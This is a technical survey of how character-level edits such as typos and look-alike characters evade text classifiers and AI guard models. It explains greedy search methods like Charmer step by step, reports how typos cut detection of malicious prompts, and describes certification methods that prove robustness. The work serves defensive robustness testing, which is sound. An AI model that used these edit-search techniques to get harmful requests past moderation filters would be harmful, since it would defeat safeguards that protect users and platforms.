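The second text is protected because no single word carries much of the evidence. Five relevant words would not be enough if one contributed +2.3 and the other four +0.2 each. The total would still be 3.1, but an edit that cut the strong word to +0.3 would lower the score to 0.1, and almost any second edit would then change the classification. The relevant words also have to be separated from each other. If all five appeared in a row, deleting a space might break the words on both sides of it, so two deletions could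 have the same effect as four edits.

*J-Miner* (2026), which describes how to extract simple scorecards from fine-tuned classifiers, gives the general rule for scores of this kind. The rule starts with the margin, the distance of the score from 0. It adds the size of every change that pushes the score further from 0 on its present side and subtracts the size of every change that pushes it the other way. A "block" decision survives exactly when the result is positive. To find the fewest edits that reverse the decision, an attacker who knew all the contributions would start with the edit that lowers the score most.

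These numbers also depend on the threshold. If the site blocked at a probability of 30% instead of 50%, the cut-off would be a score of about −0.85. The edited raffle text, at −0.6, would stay blocked, and so would the second text even with all five words misspelled. But the site would also block any harmless message whose word weights added up to more than about +0.15.

In real classifiers, a word's contribution depends on the words around it, so contributions don't simply add up. Tests on real models show that the additive approximation is still a fair guide to what happens when evidence is concentrated in a few words or spread across many.

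### Concentrated and spread-out evidence in real models

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied Laya, an open model that chooses among options the caller describes in words. They removed words from short voice-assistant requests in Portuguese and English to see which words each decision depended on. The model classified a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York as a time conversion, with a probability of 0.997. Almost all of that, 0.995, depended on the word "horária", the "time" in "time difference". For a request to be notified about calendar events, the probability was 0.9999, and removing any one word did not change the decision. The two scores were nearly the same, so an operator can't use a high score as evidence that a decision would stay the same after an edit.

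*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a small decision model on text with typos in 20% of the characters. The model changed at most 3% of its decisions on descriptions of patients in need of medical triage, but 28% on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. According to the paper, this is because a patient description mentions several symptoms that point the same way, and enough of them survive the typos, while the answer in HANS depends on the exact wording. The tasks also differ in other ways, so redundancy may not explain the whole gap, but the direction matches the toy example's prediction.

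An experiment by David and colleagues shows the last step, crossing the threshold. They trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum much like the one above, to detect malicious prompts from the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of a user's message. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless messages, it caught 97.4% of the malicious ones. With ordinary typing slips added, averaging 3.3 character edits per message, it caught 85.4%.

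The slips hardly changed how the classifier ranked messages. The chance that a random malicious message scored higher than a random harmless one fell only from 99.8% to about 99.3%. Detection fell much further because many malicious messages had scored only a little above the threshold. At a looser threshold that flagged 5% of harmless messages, the same slips lowered detection by 2.8 percentage points instead of 12.

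Classifiers that read the state at every token, not just the last one, lost at most 0.5 points to the same slips. With a typo in every second word, those that could concentrate on the most informative tokens lost about 4 points and one that averaged evenly over all tokens lost nearly 17, compared with 7 for the classifier that read only the last token. Using evidence from many tokens raises the number of edits an attacker needs, but an attacker with a large enough budget can still damage all of it.

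A judge model compared the language models' answers to clean and altered prompts, including the heavily altered ones, and rated them as responding to the same intent in 94.6% of cases. Misspelled requests that got past such a classifier would therefore usually be valid evasions.

### How far an edit moves the tokens

If broken tokens cause the damage, character edits should hurt a model more than their small size suggests. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested this at Amazon on nine models that map sentences with similar meanings to similar vectors. They corrupted sentences by either replacing characters with random ones or deleting words at the same rate. They then measured how well the similarity between vectors still matched human ratings of sentence similarity.

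The nine models kept between 87% and 89% of their original performance when 10% of the words were deleted, but between 51% and 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced. The harm from replacing characters also varied more from model to model.

Tao and colleagues measured Levenshtein distance in tokens instead of characters and divided it by the number of tokens in the clean text. Deleting 10% of the words gave a distance of about 0.1 for all five tokenisers they tested. Replacing 10% of the characters gave a distance between 0.66 and 0.86, six to ten times as much. At higher edit rates, the ratio fell towards four.

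Changing one letter disturbs the model's input more than removing a whole word. One character substitution moved the token sequence by 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one word deletion moved it by 1.0 to 1.7. The paper says one substitution disturbs the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as dropping a word, but that ratio compares equal rates of noise, not single edits. When each letter has a 10% chance of being wrong, a six-letter word has a 47% chance of containing at least one wrong letter, so character noise affects far more words than word deletion at the same rate.

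The researchers also tested whether the tokens were responsible. They trained CANINE, which reads single characters and so has no word tokens to break, in the same way as three models with ordinary tokenisers. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its performance on clean text, while the other three kept between 49% and 55%. When the researchers deleted words instead, all four did about equally well. This is good evidence that tokenisation causes a large part of the damage, though it involves only one character-level model. CANINE still lost 30%, so a filter that reads characters is also vulnerable to misspelling.

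Deleting a word changed the model's representation about three times as much as a character edit that changed the token sequence by the same amount, so token counts don't fully explain the effect. Deleting a content word removes its meaning, while the pieces of a misspelled word often keep some of it.

### Which tokenisers break most

Models on the market differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about their tokenisers. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each. The models had the same architecture, training data and starting values, but each used a different existing tokeniser. The researchers tested them on easy questions, such as the number of days in a week, and on altered versions of those questions in five languages. They measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost on the altered questions.

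The model with the TokenMonster tokeniser lost the least accuracy on average, 17%, and the one with Tekken, Mistral's tokeniser, lost the most, 27%. TokenMonster has a small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, learned only from English text. The researchers suspect that it does well because it limits the ways the same word can appear as tokens. For instance, many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster merges them. Its model also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 76% against an average of 84%, so it had less to lose.

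The averages also cover alterations, such as mathematical notation, that have little to do with typing errors. For English spelling mistakes alone, the byte-level ByT5 had the smallest loss, at 6%, and Tekken again had the largest, at 24%. The researchers observed that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more fragile, because one wrong letter turns a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. However, smaller units produce longer sequences, which take more computing time. ByT5 uses 4.4 tokens for an average English word, while most of the others use fewer than 1.5.

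A model's robustness depends on its training as well as its tokeniser. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 short requests containing the same random typos. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 26 percentage points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, but its accuracy fell almost nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two models split text in essentially the same way, so the difference probably comes from training. The test used only one random set of typos, and a different set could change the exact figures. Developers can also train a model on varied splits of the same words, which *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found to help with unusual splits but slightly reduce performance on normal text.

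A budget of three edits may therefore be harmless to one classifier and ruinous to another with the same accuracy on clean text.

### Equal distances, unequal effects

Edits also differ in their effect on a single model. Tao and colleagues kept the share of replaced characters constant and changed only their arrangement. The token distance was 0.73 per token when the replacements were scattered one by one, and 0.36 when they came in blocks of twelve neighbouring characters. The scattered edits changed the tokens about twice as much, although the Levenshtein distance was about the same. Text with scattered edits is also easier for people to read, because they can guess a word with one wrong letter but not one in which every letter is wrong.

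*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) compared 16 kinds of character-level change on the Laya model, using 566 texts. One version of the model lost under 3% of its correct answers with the least harmful kind and 72% with the most harmful. For three versions of the model, ranking the 16 kinds by how much they increased the number of tokens gave almost the same order as ranking them by answers lost, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. Changes that left the tokens mostly intact did little damage. But some kinds altered many more characters than others, so part of the correlation reflects the amount of editing.

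Occasionally an edit causes errors without splitting any word into several tokens. In the *TokSuite* questions, changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made 6 of the 14 models answer incorrectly. Both words are single tokens, so the edit replaced one familiar token with another that has a different meaning. People reading the question would hardly notice the change.

The position of an edit matters at least as much as its kind. When Brom and Weigang put random typos into 10% of the words, the accuracy of a fine-tuned Laya model on Portuguese requests fell from 97.3% to 94.4%. They then had a program choose the most damaging typo at each step. One typo was enough to change the decision for 27.5% of 200 requests, two for 59%, and three for 77.5%. A few of those typos may be swaps, which count as two edits. In one English example, dropping an "e" from "open temperature"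 made the model classify a weather query as a request to play music. The model had originally assigned a probability of 0.9999 or more to half of the decisions that the chosen typos changed.

Levenshtein distance gives every single-character edit the same weight, but the minimum evasion distance depends on the most effective edits. Testers who try only random typos will therefore tend to overestimate that distance, and a robustness proof has to allow for the most damaging edit.

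## Searching for the fewest edits that change a decision

An exhaustive search can find the fewest edits that change a classifier's decision. A program tries every text one edit away from the original, then every text two edits away, and so on until the decision changes. The result is exact because the program has already ruled out every text with fewer edits. This search is practical for one edit but usually not for two.

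### The size of the edit ball

Take a text of 60 characters written with 27 symbols, the lower-case letters and the space. Its edit ball for k = 1 contains:

- The text itself.
- 1,560 texts with a substitution, because each of the 60 characters can become any of 26 others.
- 1,587 texts with an insertion. There are 61 places for 27 symbols, or 1,647 combinations, but inserting an "f" just before an existing "f" gives the same text as inserting it just after. One combination per character therefore drops out.
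- Up to 60 texts with a deletion. Deleting either "f" from "raffle" gives the same result, so double letters reduce the number.

For a text of n characters and an alphabet of q symbols, at most n(2q − 1) + q + 1 texts lie within one edit, counting the original. With 60 characters and 27 symbols, that is 3,208 texts. For a fixed alphabet, the maximum grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

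Real texts also use digits and punctuation, and many are longer. In their 2025 paper on certified robustness, Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted the texts within one edit of those in two standard collections. The largest count for a single text was 33,742 in SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled positive or negative, and 85,686 in AG-News, a set of news items sorted into four topics. An earlier study had allowed only replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key, which left at most 206 texts to check for SST-2 and 722 for AG-News.

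A computer can check every text within one edit of the original. With a very small classifier, this took an average of 2 to 4 seconds for a review sentence and 15 to 29 seconds for a news item. The much longer articles in a fake-news collection took 16 to 20 minutes each, and the researchers limited that test to 50 articles.

A second edit can follow any possible first edit, so the number of texts to check multiplies. The table below counts only texts that differ from the 60-character example by substitutions, which leaves out most of the texts within the edit budget. The times assume a classifier that scores 10,000 texts per second.

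| Substitutions | Texts | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | about 1.2 million | 2 minutes |
| 3 | about 601 million | 17 hours |
| 4 | about 223 billion | 8 months |
| 5 | about 65 trillion | 206 years |

A typical AG-News item has about 240 characters. Allowing a second edit multiplies the number of texts to check by roughly ten thousand, which would turn 16 seconds of checking into nearly two days. In the 2025 experiments, the exhaustive check ran out of time at two edits on all four collections. A better exact method is unlikely to help in general. Abad Rocamora and colleagues noted in 2024 that the problem is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, a mathematically simple kind, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

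### Greedy search

A greedy search gives up the guarantee in exchange for speed. It makes one edit at a time, always choosing the one that does the most damage, and never goes back on a choice. Charmer, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, is the search behind the average of 3.68 edits quoted earlier for news items. It works like this:

1. Rank the positions. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 places for an edit, namely the characters themselves and the gaps before, between and after them. The program puts a space in each place in turn and records how far the margin falls. Where there is already a space, it deletes it.
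2. Keep the 20 positions where the margin fell most.
3. At each of these positions, try every symbol in the alphabet, and also try a deletion if there is a character there.
4. Keep the text with the smallest margin. If the predicted class has changed, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the new text, until the edit budget runs out.

The paper describes step 4 as choosing the edit that raises the loss most. The loss here is the margin with its sign reversed, so this is the same as choosing the edit that lowers the margin most.

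For the 60-character example, one round of the greedy search takes 121 trials to rank the positions and 560 to test the edits. Five rounds take about 3,400 trials, compared with more than 65 trillion for an exhaustive check. The number of trials in a greedy search grows in proportion to the number of edits instead of exponentially. But the search needs the classifier's scores, because decisions alone would give it almost nothing to rank.

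### From DeepWordBug to Charmer

DeepWordBug, an early method published by Gao and colleagues in 2018, measures how much accuracy a classifier loses to a fixed number of edits, rather than searching for the fewest edits that change a decision. It scores each word once, for example by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word and noting the change in the classifier's output. Then it puts a random typo into the highest-scoring words, one at a time, until it reaches the edit limit. The published algorithm does not check whether another letter would have worked better, or whether the decision has already changed.

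For classifiers that read whole words, the drop in accuracy depended almost entirely on how the attack ranked words for editing. With a budget of 30 edits, typos in randomly chosen words lowered accuracy on AG-News only from 90.5% to 89.3%, while typos in the words that the best ranking put first lowered it to 21.3%. The kind of typo made little difference, because almost any misspelling produced a word outside the classifier's vocabulary.

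When a classifier reads pieces of words, different typos produce different inputs. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tried every permitted edit instead of a random one. If none changed the decision, they kept the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most and tried every permitted edit on the remaining words. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit and 24.6% with two. They counted a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit, whereas Levenshtein distance counts it as two.

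The search lowered accuracy much further when it had more edits to choose from. One swap lowered BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, while one insertion lowered it to 46.2%, almost as far as when the search could use any kind of edit. Pruthi and colleagues kept the first and last letters of each word fixed, so a nine-letter word allowed six swaps but had eight places to insert any of 26 letters. A classifier that read whole words lost less accuracy than BERT, falling from 79.2% to 58.6% with one edit of any kind. It treated most misspellings as identical, which gave the search fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

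Pruthi and colleagues also excluded short words and common function words, to keep the text easy to read. Charmer has none of these restrictions and can edit any character, including spaces and punctuation. Unlike DeepWordBug, it ranks positions instead of words and ranks them again after each edit, because one edit can change which parts of the text matter most. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran all three methods against the same BERT news classifier.

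| Search method | Success rate | Average edits when successful | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (2018) | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 |
| Pruthi and colleagues (2019) | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 |
| Charmer, testing 1 position per round | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 |
| Charmer, testing 20 positions per round | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |

Every row used the same classifier, so an edit count means little without the name of the search method. In the last two rows, which used the same method, testing 20 positions per round instead of one took almost three times as long but found more label changes with fewer edits.

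Charmer changed BERT's decision on every film review that BERT had classified correctly, using an average of 1.47 edits. In a separate run that allowed only one edit, it succeeded on 64% of these reviews, so the other 36% must have needed about 2.3 edits on average. News items took more edits, perhaps because they are longer and contain more evidence of their topic. Charmer's edits to them tended to be near the beginning, where most items have their headline.

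### Averages that leave out the failures

These averages include only texts on which the search succeeded. A weak search succeeds mostly on texts that need few edits, so its average can look better than a strong search's.

On QNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, the method of Pruthi and colleagues needed 1.57 edits on average, while Charmer needed 1.94. But the older method succeeded on 17.70% of the texts and Charmer on 97.68%. Charmer's average is higher because it includes many harder texts that the older method failed on.

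Comparing the two methods at a fixed edit budget removes the illusion. Every success takes at least one edit, so with an average of 1.94, at most 47% of Charmer's successes can have taken three or more. At least 53% took one or two, so with a budget of two edits, Charmer changes the decision on at least about 52% of all the texts. The older method does so on at most 17.70%.

The same bias affects the news results in the other direction. DeepWordBug's average of 11.75 leaves out the 39% of texts on which it failed, many of which were probably difficult. Charmer's average of 3.68 includes most of those texts, so the gap between the two methods is probably wider than the gap between their averages. Testers can avoid the problem by counting each failure as "more than the budget" and reporting the share of texts solved at each number of edits.

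### How close greedy search comes to the minimum

A greedy search can miss the smallest set of edits that changes a decision because it chooses each edit by its immediate effect. Suppose a classifier labels the review "A moving and funny film with a fine cast" as positive, with a margin of 2.0. Misspelling "fine" lowers the margin by 0.9. Misspelling either "moving" or "funny" lowers it by only 0.5, because the other word still supports the positive label. Misspelling both lowers it by 2.1, which is enough to change the label, but a greedy search would start with "fine" because it has the largest effect of any single word.

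| Words misspelled | Margin |
|---|---|
| none | 2.0 |
| "fine" | 1.1 |
| "fine", "moving" | 0.6 |
| "fine", "moving", "funny" | −1.0 |
| "moving", "funny" | −0.1 |

The greedy search misspells "fine" first and then has to misspell both of the other words, so it reports three edits when the minimum is two. A beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step instead of one, can avoid this mistake. If it kept the best two here, one would have "moving" or "funny" misspelled after the first round, and the search would misspell the other in the second. Keeping more texts takes proportionally more trials, and the search can still miss a combination of edits that each seem to have little effect alone.

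Comparing a greedy search with the exhaustive check at one edit shows how much the greedy search misses. For a small convolutional news classifier, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that 47.90% of the texts kept their correct label when Charmer was limited to one edit. When they tried every text within one edit, 47.87% did. These are averages over three trained versions of the model and 1,000 news items, so Charmer missed about one case in 3,000. Across all 12 combinations of text collection and training method, the gap was at most 0.17 percentage points.

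The agreement is excellent, but it covers only part of the method. With one edit, Charmer would be the same as the exhaustive check if it tried every position, so the comparison tests only whether the best edit is usually at one of the 20 positions Charmer keeps. It can't test for the mistake in the film review example, which can happen only when Charmer chooses two or more edits in sequence.

The type of model also makes the task easier. These classifiers have a single layer that processes windows of 5 or 10 characters and adds up the results. The effects of edits in two distant words also add up, so "moving" and "funny" could not reinforce each other as they do in the example. Such interactions are possible in BERT and large language models, where every word can influence how the model processes every other word. The small news classifier was also much less accurate than BERT, with 65.23%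 of its labels correct before any edits.

For BERT, the researchers compared Charmer's choice of positions with a search of all positions, again using one edit on film reviews. The success rate kept rising as Charmer tested more positions, but only slowly beyond 20, so they judged that testing more was not worth the extra computing time. That trade-off is sensible for an attack, but a tester who wants the tightest possible bound might test more positions.

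With two edits, the uncertainty is much larger. Charmer left 32.97% of the texts correctly classified by the same small news model, and the researchers' proof method could guarantee this for only 11.60%. The true share is somewhere between the two, and the exhaustive check that would have determined it exactly ran out of time.

### Cyberbullying classifiers

News topics and film reviews are convenient for developing search methods, but a filter has to recognise harmful text. *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, by Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, tested greedy searches against classifiers that detect bullying on social media, using 19,994 tweets and about 3,200 longer comment threads from Instagram and Vine. One search replaced influential words with near-synonyms. The other replaced single characters with similar-looking ones and kept the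 replacements that lowered the classifier's confidence most.

The researchers report success rates of up to 88% for word changes and 44% for character changes, but their detailed results include a character-level rate of 49%. That rate was for a simple classifier that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours in the training data. The classifier was a poor filter even before the edits, finding only 29% of the bullying tweets.

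| Classifier and texts | Success with character changes | Average characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, Instagram | 44% | 19.1 |
| GRU, tweets | 42% | 5.9 |
| GRU, Vine | 39% | 5.6 |
| GRU, Instagram | 8% | 4.6 |
| CyberBERT, tweets | 10% | 8.2 |
| CyberBERT, Vine | 8% | 43.8 |

Naive Bayes adds up evidence from separate words, a GRU is a small neural network that reads a text in sequence, and CyberBERT is a version of BERT trained to detect bullying. The GRU failed against 88% of the word changes. CyberBERT resisted both searches best among the neural networks, and word changes succeeded against it 10% to 15% of the time. Juarez and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are more robust.

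The search may explain part of that result. The character search in the CyberBERT study allowed only look-alike substitutions, with no insertions, deletions or ordinary typos, so its low success rate is weak evidence of robustness. Charmer changed BERT's decisions on 97% to 100% of the texts in five ordinary tasks, although detecting bullying is a different task and CyberBERT could be harder to mislead.

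The study also has no character-level results for one of its neural networks, an LSTM that reads whole words. Every altered word was missing from the LSTM's vocabulary, so the researchers considered the attack inapplicable. Yet Gao and colleagues made classifiers fail by turning important words into unknown ones. The missing result is therefore not evidence that the LSTM is robust.

These figures can't be turned into evasion distances for a filter. The word search was meant to change decisions in either direction, so some of its successes may be harmless posts that the classifier began to flag. The averages leave out all the failures, and the study doesn't report how many posts needed one change and how many needed ten.

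### The missing measurements for guard models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that report the distribution of evasion distances for a guard model. The closest studies alter texts at random or in fixed ways and measure how much worse the models perform.

The noisy texts in *PL-Guard*, which differ from the originals by an average of 54.2 edits, are one example. *LionGuard 2* (2025) presents a moderation model for the languages of Singapore and includes a similar test on Singlish, the local form of English. The test used five copies of each text, with random changes to capitalisation, punctuation and spelling. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The two tests calculate F1 differently and use different noise, so scores are comparable only within a row.

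| Model | Test | F1 on clean text | F1 on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Polish | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Polish | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| WildGuard | Polish | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1, given only category names | Polish | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, given only category names | Polish | 0.690 | 0.703 |
| LionGuard 2 | Singlish | 0.871 | 0.856 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Singlish | 0.640 | 0.522 |
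| LionGuard 1 | Singlish | 0.584 | 0.642 |

Two models did better on the noisy text. Random changes can correct some mistakes while causing others, so the net effect may be small even if many decisions change. A search for the fewest edits instead starts from texts the model classifies correctly and looks only for changes that make it misclassify them.

LionGuard 2's performance dropped very little with the added noise, which is good news for users who make ordinary typing mistakes. But like the random typos in the previous section, this noise shows little about the most damaging edits.

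*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests language models as moderators of Chinese text whose characters have altered forms. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.1 percentage points across 12 models, and the average drop ranged from 5.6 to 6.9 points when the researchers left out any one model. These averages are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't show how many edits it takes to change each decision.

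*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* gives a histogram of the number of words changed in successful attacks on three misinformation classifiers. Among attacks that changed one to three words, most were against a BiLSTM, an older type of network, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT. For attacks that changed four or more words, the order was reversed. The researchers explain that a more robust model still fails, but only after more changes. A single success rate measured with a large edit budget would hide that difference.

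Similar measurements are technically feasible on guard models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer on Llama 2-Chat 7B, from the same family as the model behind the original Llama Guard. They instructed it to classify texts and used the probabilities of the possible answers as scores, much as guard models do. A faster version of the search, which tested only one position per round, changed 95.47% of the correct decisions on film reviews with 2.55 edits on average, and 93.51% on QNLI with 2.40.

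Llama Guard's training is different, so its distances could be much larger or smaller. The search took 1.5 to 5.7 seconds per text. At that speed, testing a thousand blocked requests would take 25 to 95 minutes on one graphics processor, and longer if the guard model has to process lengthy safety guidelines with each request.

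## Proving that no small number of edits is enough

A search can miss an evasion, so ruling one out requires a proof that covers every text within the edit budget. Beyond one edit, there are usually too many such texts to check individually. Some researchers instead calculate the most that a single edit can change the classifier's score. Others rebuild the classifier so that it decides by a vote among many copies of the text, each with most of its words missing.

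### How far one edit can move the score

LipsLev, a 2025 proof method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, calculates the certified radius by dividing the margin g by G, an upper bound on how much one edit can change g, and rounding down. The difficulty is finding a G small enough to be useful.

The classifiers in question process a text in three stages, and the method finds a bound for each:

- **Characters.** The model turns each character into a vector of 150 numbers. Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one vector, and a substitution replaces one vector with another. The largest possible change, A, is the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between any two, whichever is larger.
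- **Patterns.** If the pattern detectors read 10 characters at a time, each vector passes through ten windows, once in each position. B adds up the most that each position can magnify a change.
- **Scores.** The model adds up the detectors' outputs over the whole text and weighs the totals to get a score for each class. C measures how differently it weighs them for the two classes under comparison.

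The bound is G = A × B × C, and a model with more layers of detectors has one factor B for each layer. Between the stages, the text is a sequence of vectors, which Levenshtein distance can't compare, so the proof uses a related measure called ERP distance. In ERP distance, inserting or deleting a vector counts as its length, and a substitution counts as the distance between the old vector and the new one.

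Because the outputs are added up, the method can handle insertions and deletions. An extra letter near the beginning shifts everything after it, but the windows that don't contain the new letter add the same amounts to the total as before. Earlier proof methods needed texts of a fixed length, so they covered only substitutions.

Suppose A = 1.2, C = 0.8, and each of ten window positions can magnify a change by 0.5, so B = 5. Then G = 4.8. A text with a margin of 2.6 has a certified radius of 2.6/4.8, or 0.54. This rounds down to 0, so the method can't guarantee robustness to even one edit. With G = 1, the same margin would give a radius of 2.

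Dividing the finished model's scores by 4.8 would reduce G to 1 but also reduce the margin to 0.54. The researchers instead divide each layer's output by that layer's bound during training, so the model has to learn wide margins while G stays at or below 1.

This constraint lowers accuracy a lot. Models with ordinary training labelled 86% to 89% of film reviews correctly, but their G ranged from 129 to 2,850, and the method could not certify any of their decisions. Models trained with the constraint labelled 63% to 67% correctly, and the method certified 7% to 11% of the reviews at one edit. The researchers also tried penalising a large G during training. With the strongest penalty, one version had a G of almost zero and 55.7% of its decisions were both correct and certified, but only because it gave nearly every review the same label.

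### The gap between proof and search

The table shows the results on four text collections. The results for each collection come from the version of the classifier with the highest proved share at two edits. All figures are percentages of the test texts.

| Collection | Correct before edits | Proved at one edit | Exact value at one edit | Proved at two edits | Left by search at two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
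| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80 | 38.80 | 62.07 | 13.93 | 46.47 |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.69 | 18.69 | 45.22 | 1.83 | 26.11 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 69.57 | 28.73 | 61.00 | 6.80 | 52.20 |
| Fake-News (long articles) | 98.00 | 91.33 | 92.00 | 75.33 | 79.33 |

The exact values come from trying every text within one edit. On AG-News, 62.07% of the items keep their correct label under any single edit. LipsLev proves this for 38.80% of the items, just under two thirds of those that are robust. At two edits, the true robust accuracy is between the 13.93% that is proven and the 46.47% still correctly labelled after the greedy search.

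The proven bound is so loose because G combines the worst case at every stage. It assumes that the most damaging character lands where the detectors magnify it most, and that the final weights then have their most harmful effect. A real edit seldom meets all these conditions at once. The proof repeats these assumptions for each edit in the budget, so the bound usually gets looser as k grows.

In exchange, LipsLev is fast, taking about a hundredth of a second per AG-News item, compared with 29 seconds for trying every text within one edit. An older technique, interval bound propagation, proved more film review sentences robust to one edit than LipsLev did, up to 33.94%. But it has to run part of the model on every text within the edit limit, and it took longer than checking them all directly.

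Longer texts were easier to certify. The AG-News items that LipsLev certified at one edit averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228. The exhaustive check showed the same pattern, so the classifiers themselves are more robust on longer texts.

None of this applies yet to guard models, which are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles. A tokeniser sits between the characters and the model, and nobody has bounded how much one edit can change the tokeniser's output. Transformers also have no finite limit on how much they can magnify a change in their input, so the product can't include a factor for them. Dropping the tokeniser would remove the first obstacle, but transformers that read single characters have done poorly on tasks such as classifying film reviews.

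### Voting on texts with missing words

Randomised smoothing avoids these obstacles because it treats the model as a black box. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, developed a version for edit distance that works by deleting parts of the input at random. They used it to detect malicious software, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended it to texts with any number of classes. The procedure is:

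1. Make a copy of the text and delete each word with a fixed probability, p_del, such as 0.9.
2. Let an ordinary classifier label what remains.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The score of each class is the share of copies that received its label.
4. Return the class with the highest score.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. In some copies, the random deletions remove all r of them, and those copies look exactly as they would have without the attack. This happens with probability p_del to the power r. In the worst case, every other copy switches from the top class to the runner-up. The top class then loses a share of 1 − p_del^r and the runner-up gains the same amount, so the decision is safe as long as the original gap between their scores is greater than 2(1 − p_del^r). Solving for r gives the certified radius:

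r = log base p_del of (2 + runner-up score − top score)/2, rounded down.

With p_del = 0.9 and scores of 0.95 for the top class and 0.05 for the runner-up, the fraction is 1.10/2 = 0.55. Its logarithm to base 0.9 is 5.67, so the radius is 5. After five replaced words, 59% of the copies are unaffected, and the worst possible scores are 0.54 and 0.46. After six, those scores are 0.48 and 0.52, so the decision could flip.

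The same formula covers insertions and deletions, although the procedure only deletes words. If the attacker inserts a word, any copy that drops that word matches a possible copy of the original. If the attacker deletes a word, copies of the remaining text match copies of the original that lost the same word by chance. In the worst case, replacing a word does at least as much damage as inserting or deleting one, so the radius for all three kinds of edit is the same as for substitutions alone.

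Unlike LipsLev's guarantee, this one is statistical. Trying every possible set of deletions would take too long, so the program estimates the scores from a sample and allows for sampling error. In the text experiments, it used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to calculate the radius, at a confidence level of 95%. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so an operator who certifies the vote but runs the ordinary classifier on live messages has no guarantee.

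### A ceiling set by the noise

The top score can't exceed 1, and the runner-up's can't fall below 0. At those limits, the fraction in the formula is 1/2, and the logarithm of 1/2 to base 0.9 is 6.58. So at a deletion rate of 90%, no text can have a radius above 6, however confident the classifier is. This is because more than half of the copies have to be free of the attacker's words, and with seven replaced words only 48% are.

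A higher deletion rate raises the ceiling but leaves the classifier with fewer words. The last two columns show the average number of words left in a typical AG-News item and a typical article from SatNews, a collection for detecting unreliable news.

| Deletion rate | Highest possible radius | Left of 38 words | Left of 385 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 8 | 77 |
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 39 |
| 95% | 13 | 2 | 19 |
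| 99% | 68 | 0.4 | 4 |

Classifiers work surprisingly well on texts with missing words if they have been trained on such texts. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with words deleted at random. In their 2024 results, the radius is measured in words, and the accuracy columns compare an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with the vote.

| Collection | Deletion rate | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Highest possible radius |
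|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (spam email) | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

For spam email and LUN, the median radius equals the ceiling, meaning at least half of those texts got the largest radius that the deletion rate allows. The noise therefore limited the result more than the classifier did. Film reviews are about as long as the spam emails, but their median radius is only 2. The paper notes that a review's verdict can depend on a single word such as "not", while signs of unreliable news are usually spread over the whole article. A moderation filter would probably receive both kinds of text. A long advertisement full of gambling terms should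 keep its label with most of its words missing, but a short threat might not.

A single deletion rate also suits some texts better than others. Deleting 90% of the words leaves about 100 in a 1,000-word email, which may be more than the classifier needs, but only one in a ten-word message. *AdaptDel*, from November 2025, lets the rate rise with length. If the average text has 230 words and the minimum rate is 90%, the method is meant to leave about 23 words in every text longer than that. It would delete 97.7% of the 1,000-word email, and at that rate up to 29 substitutions could be safe instead of 6. The proof is harder than for a fixed rate because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate.

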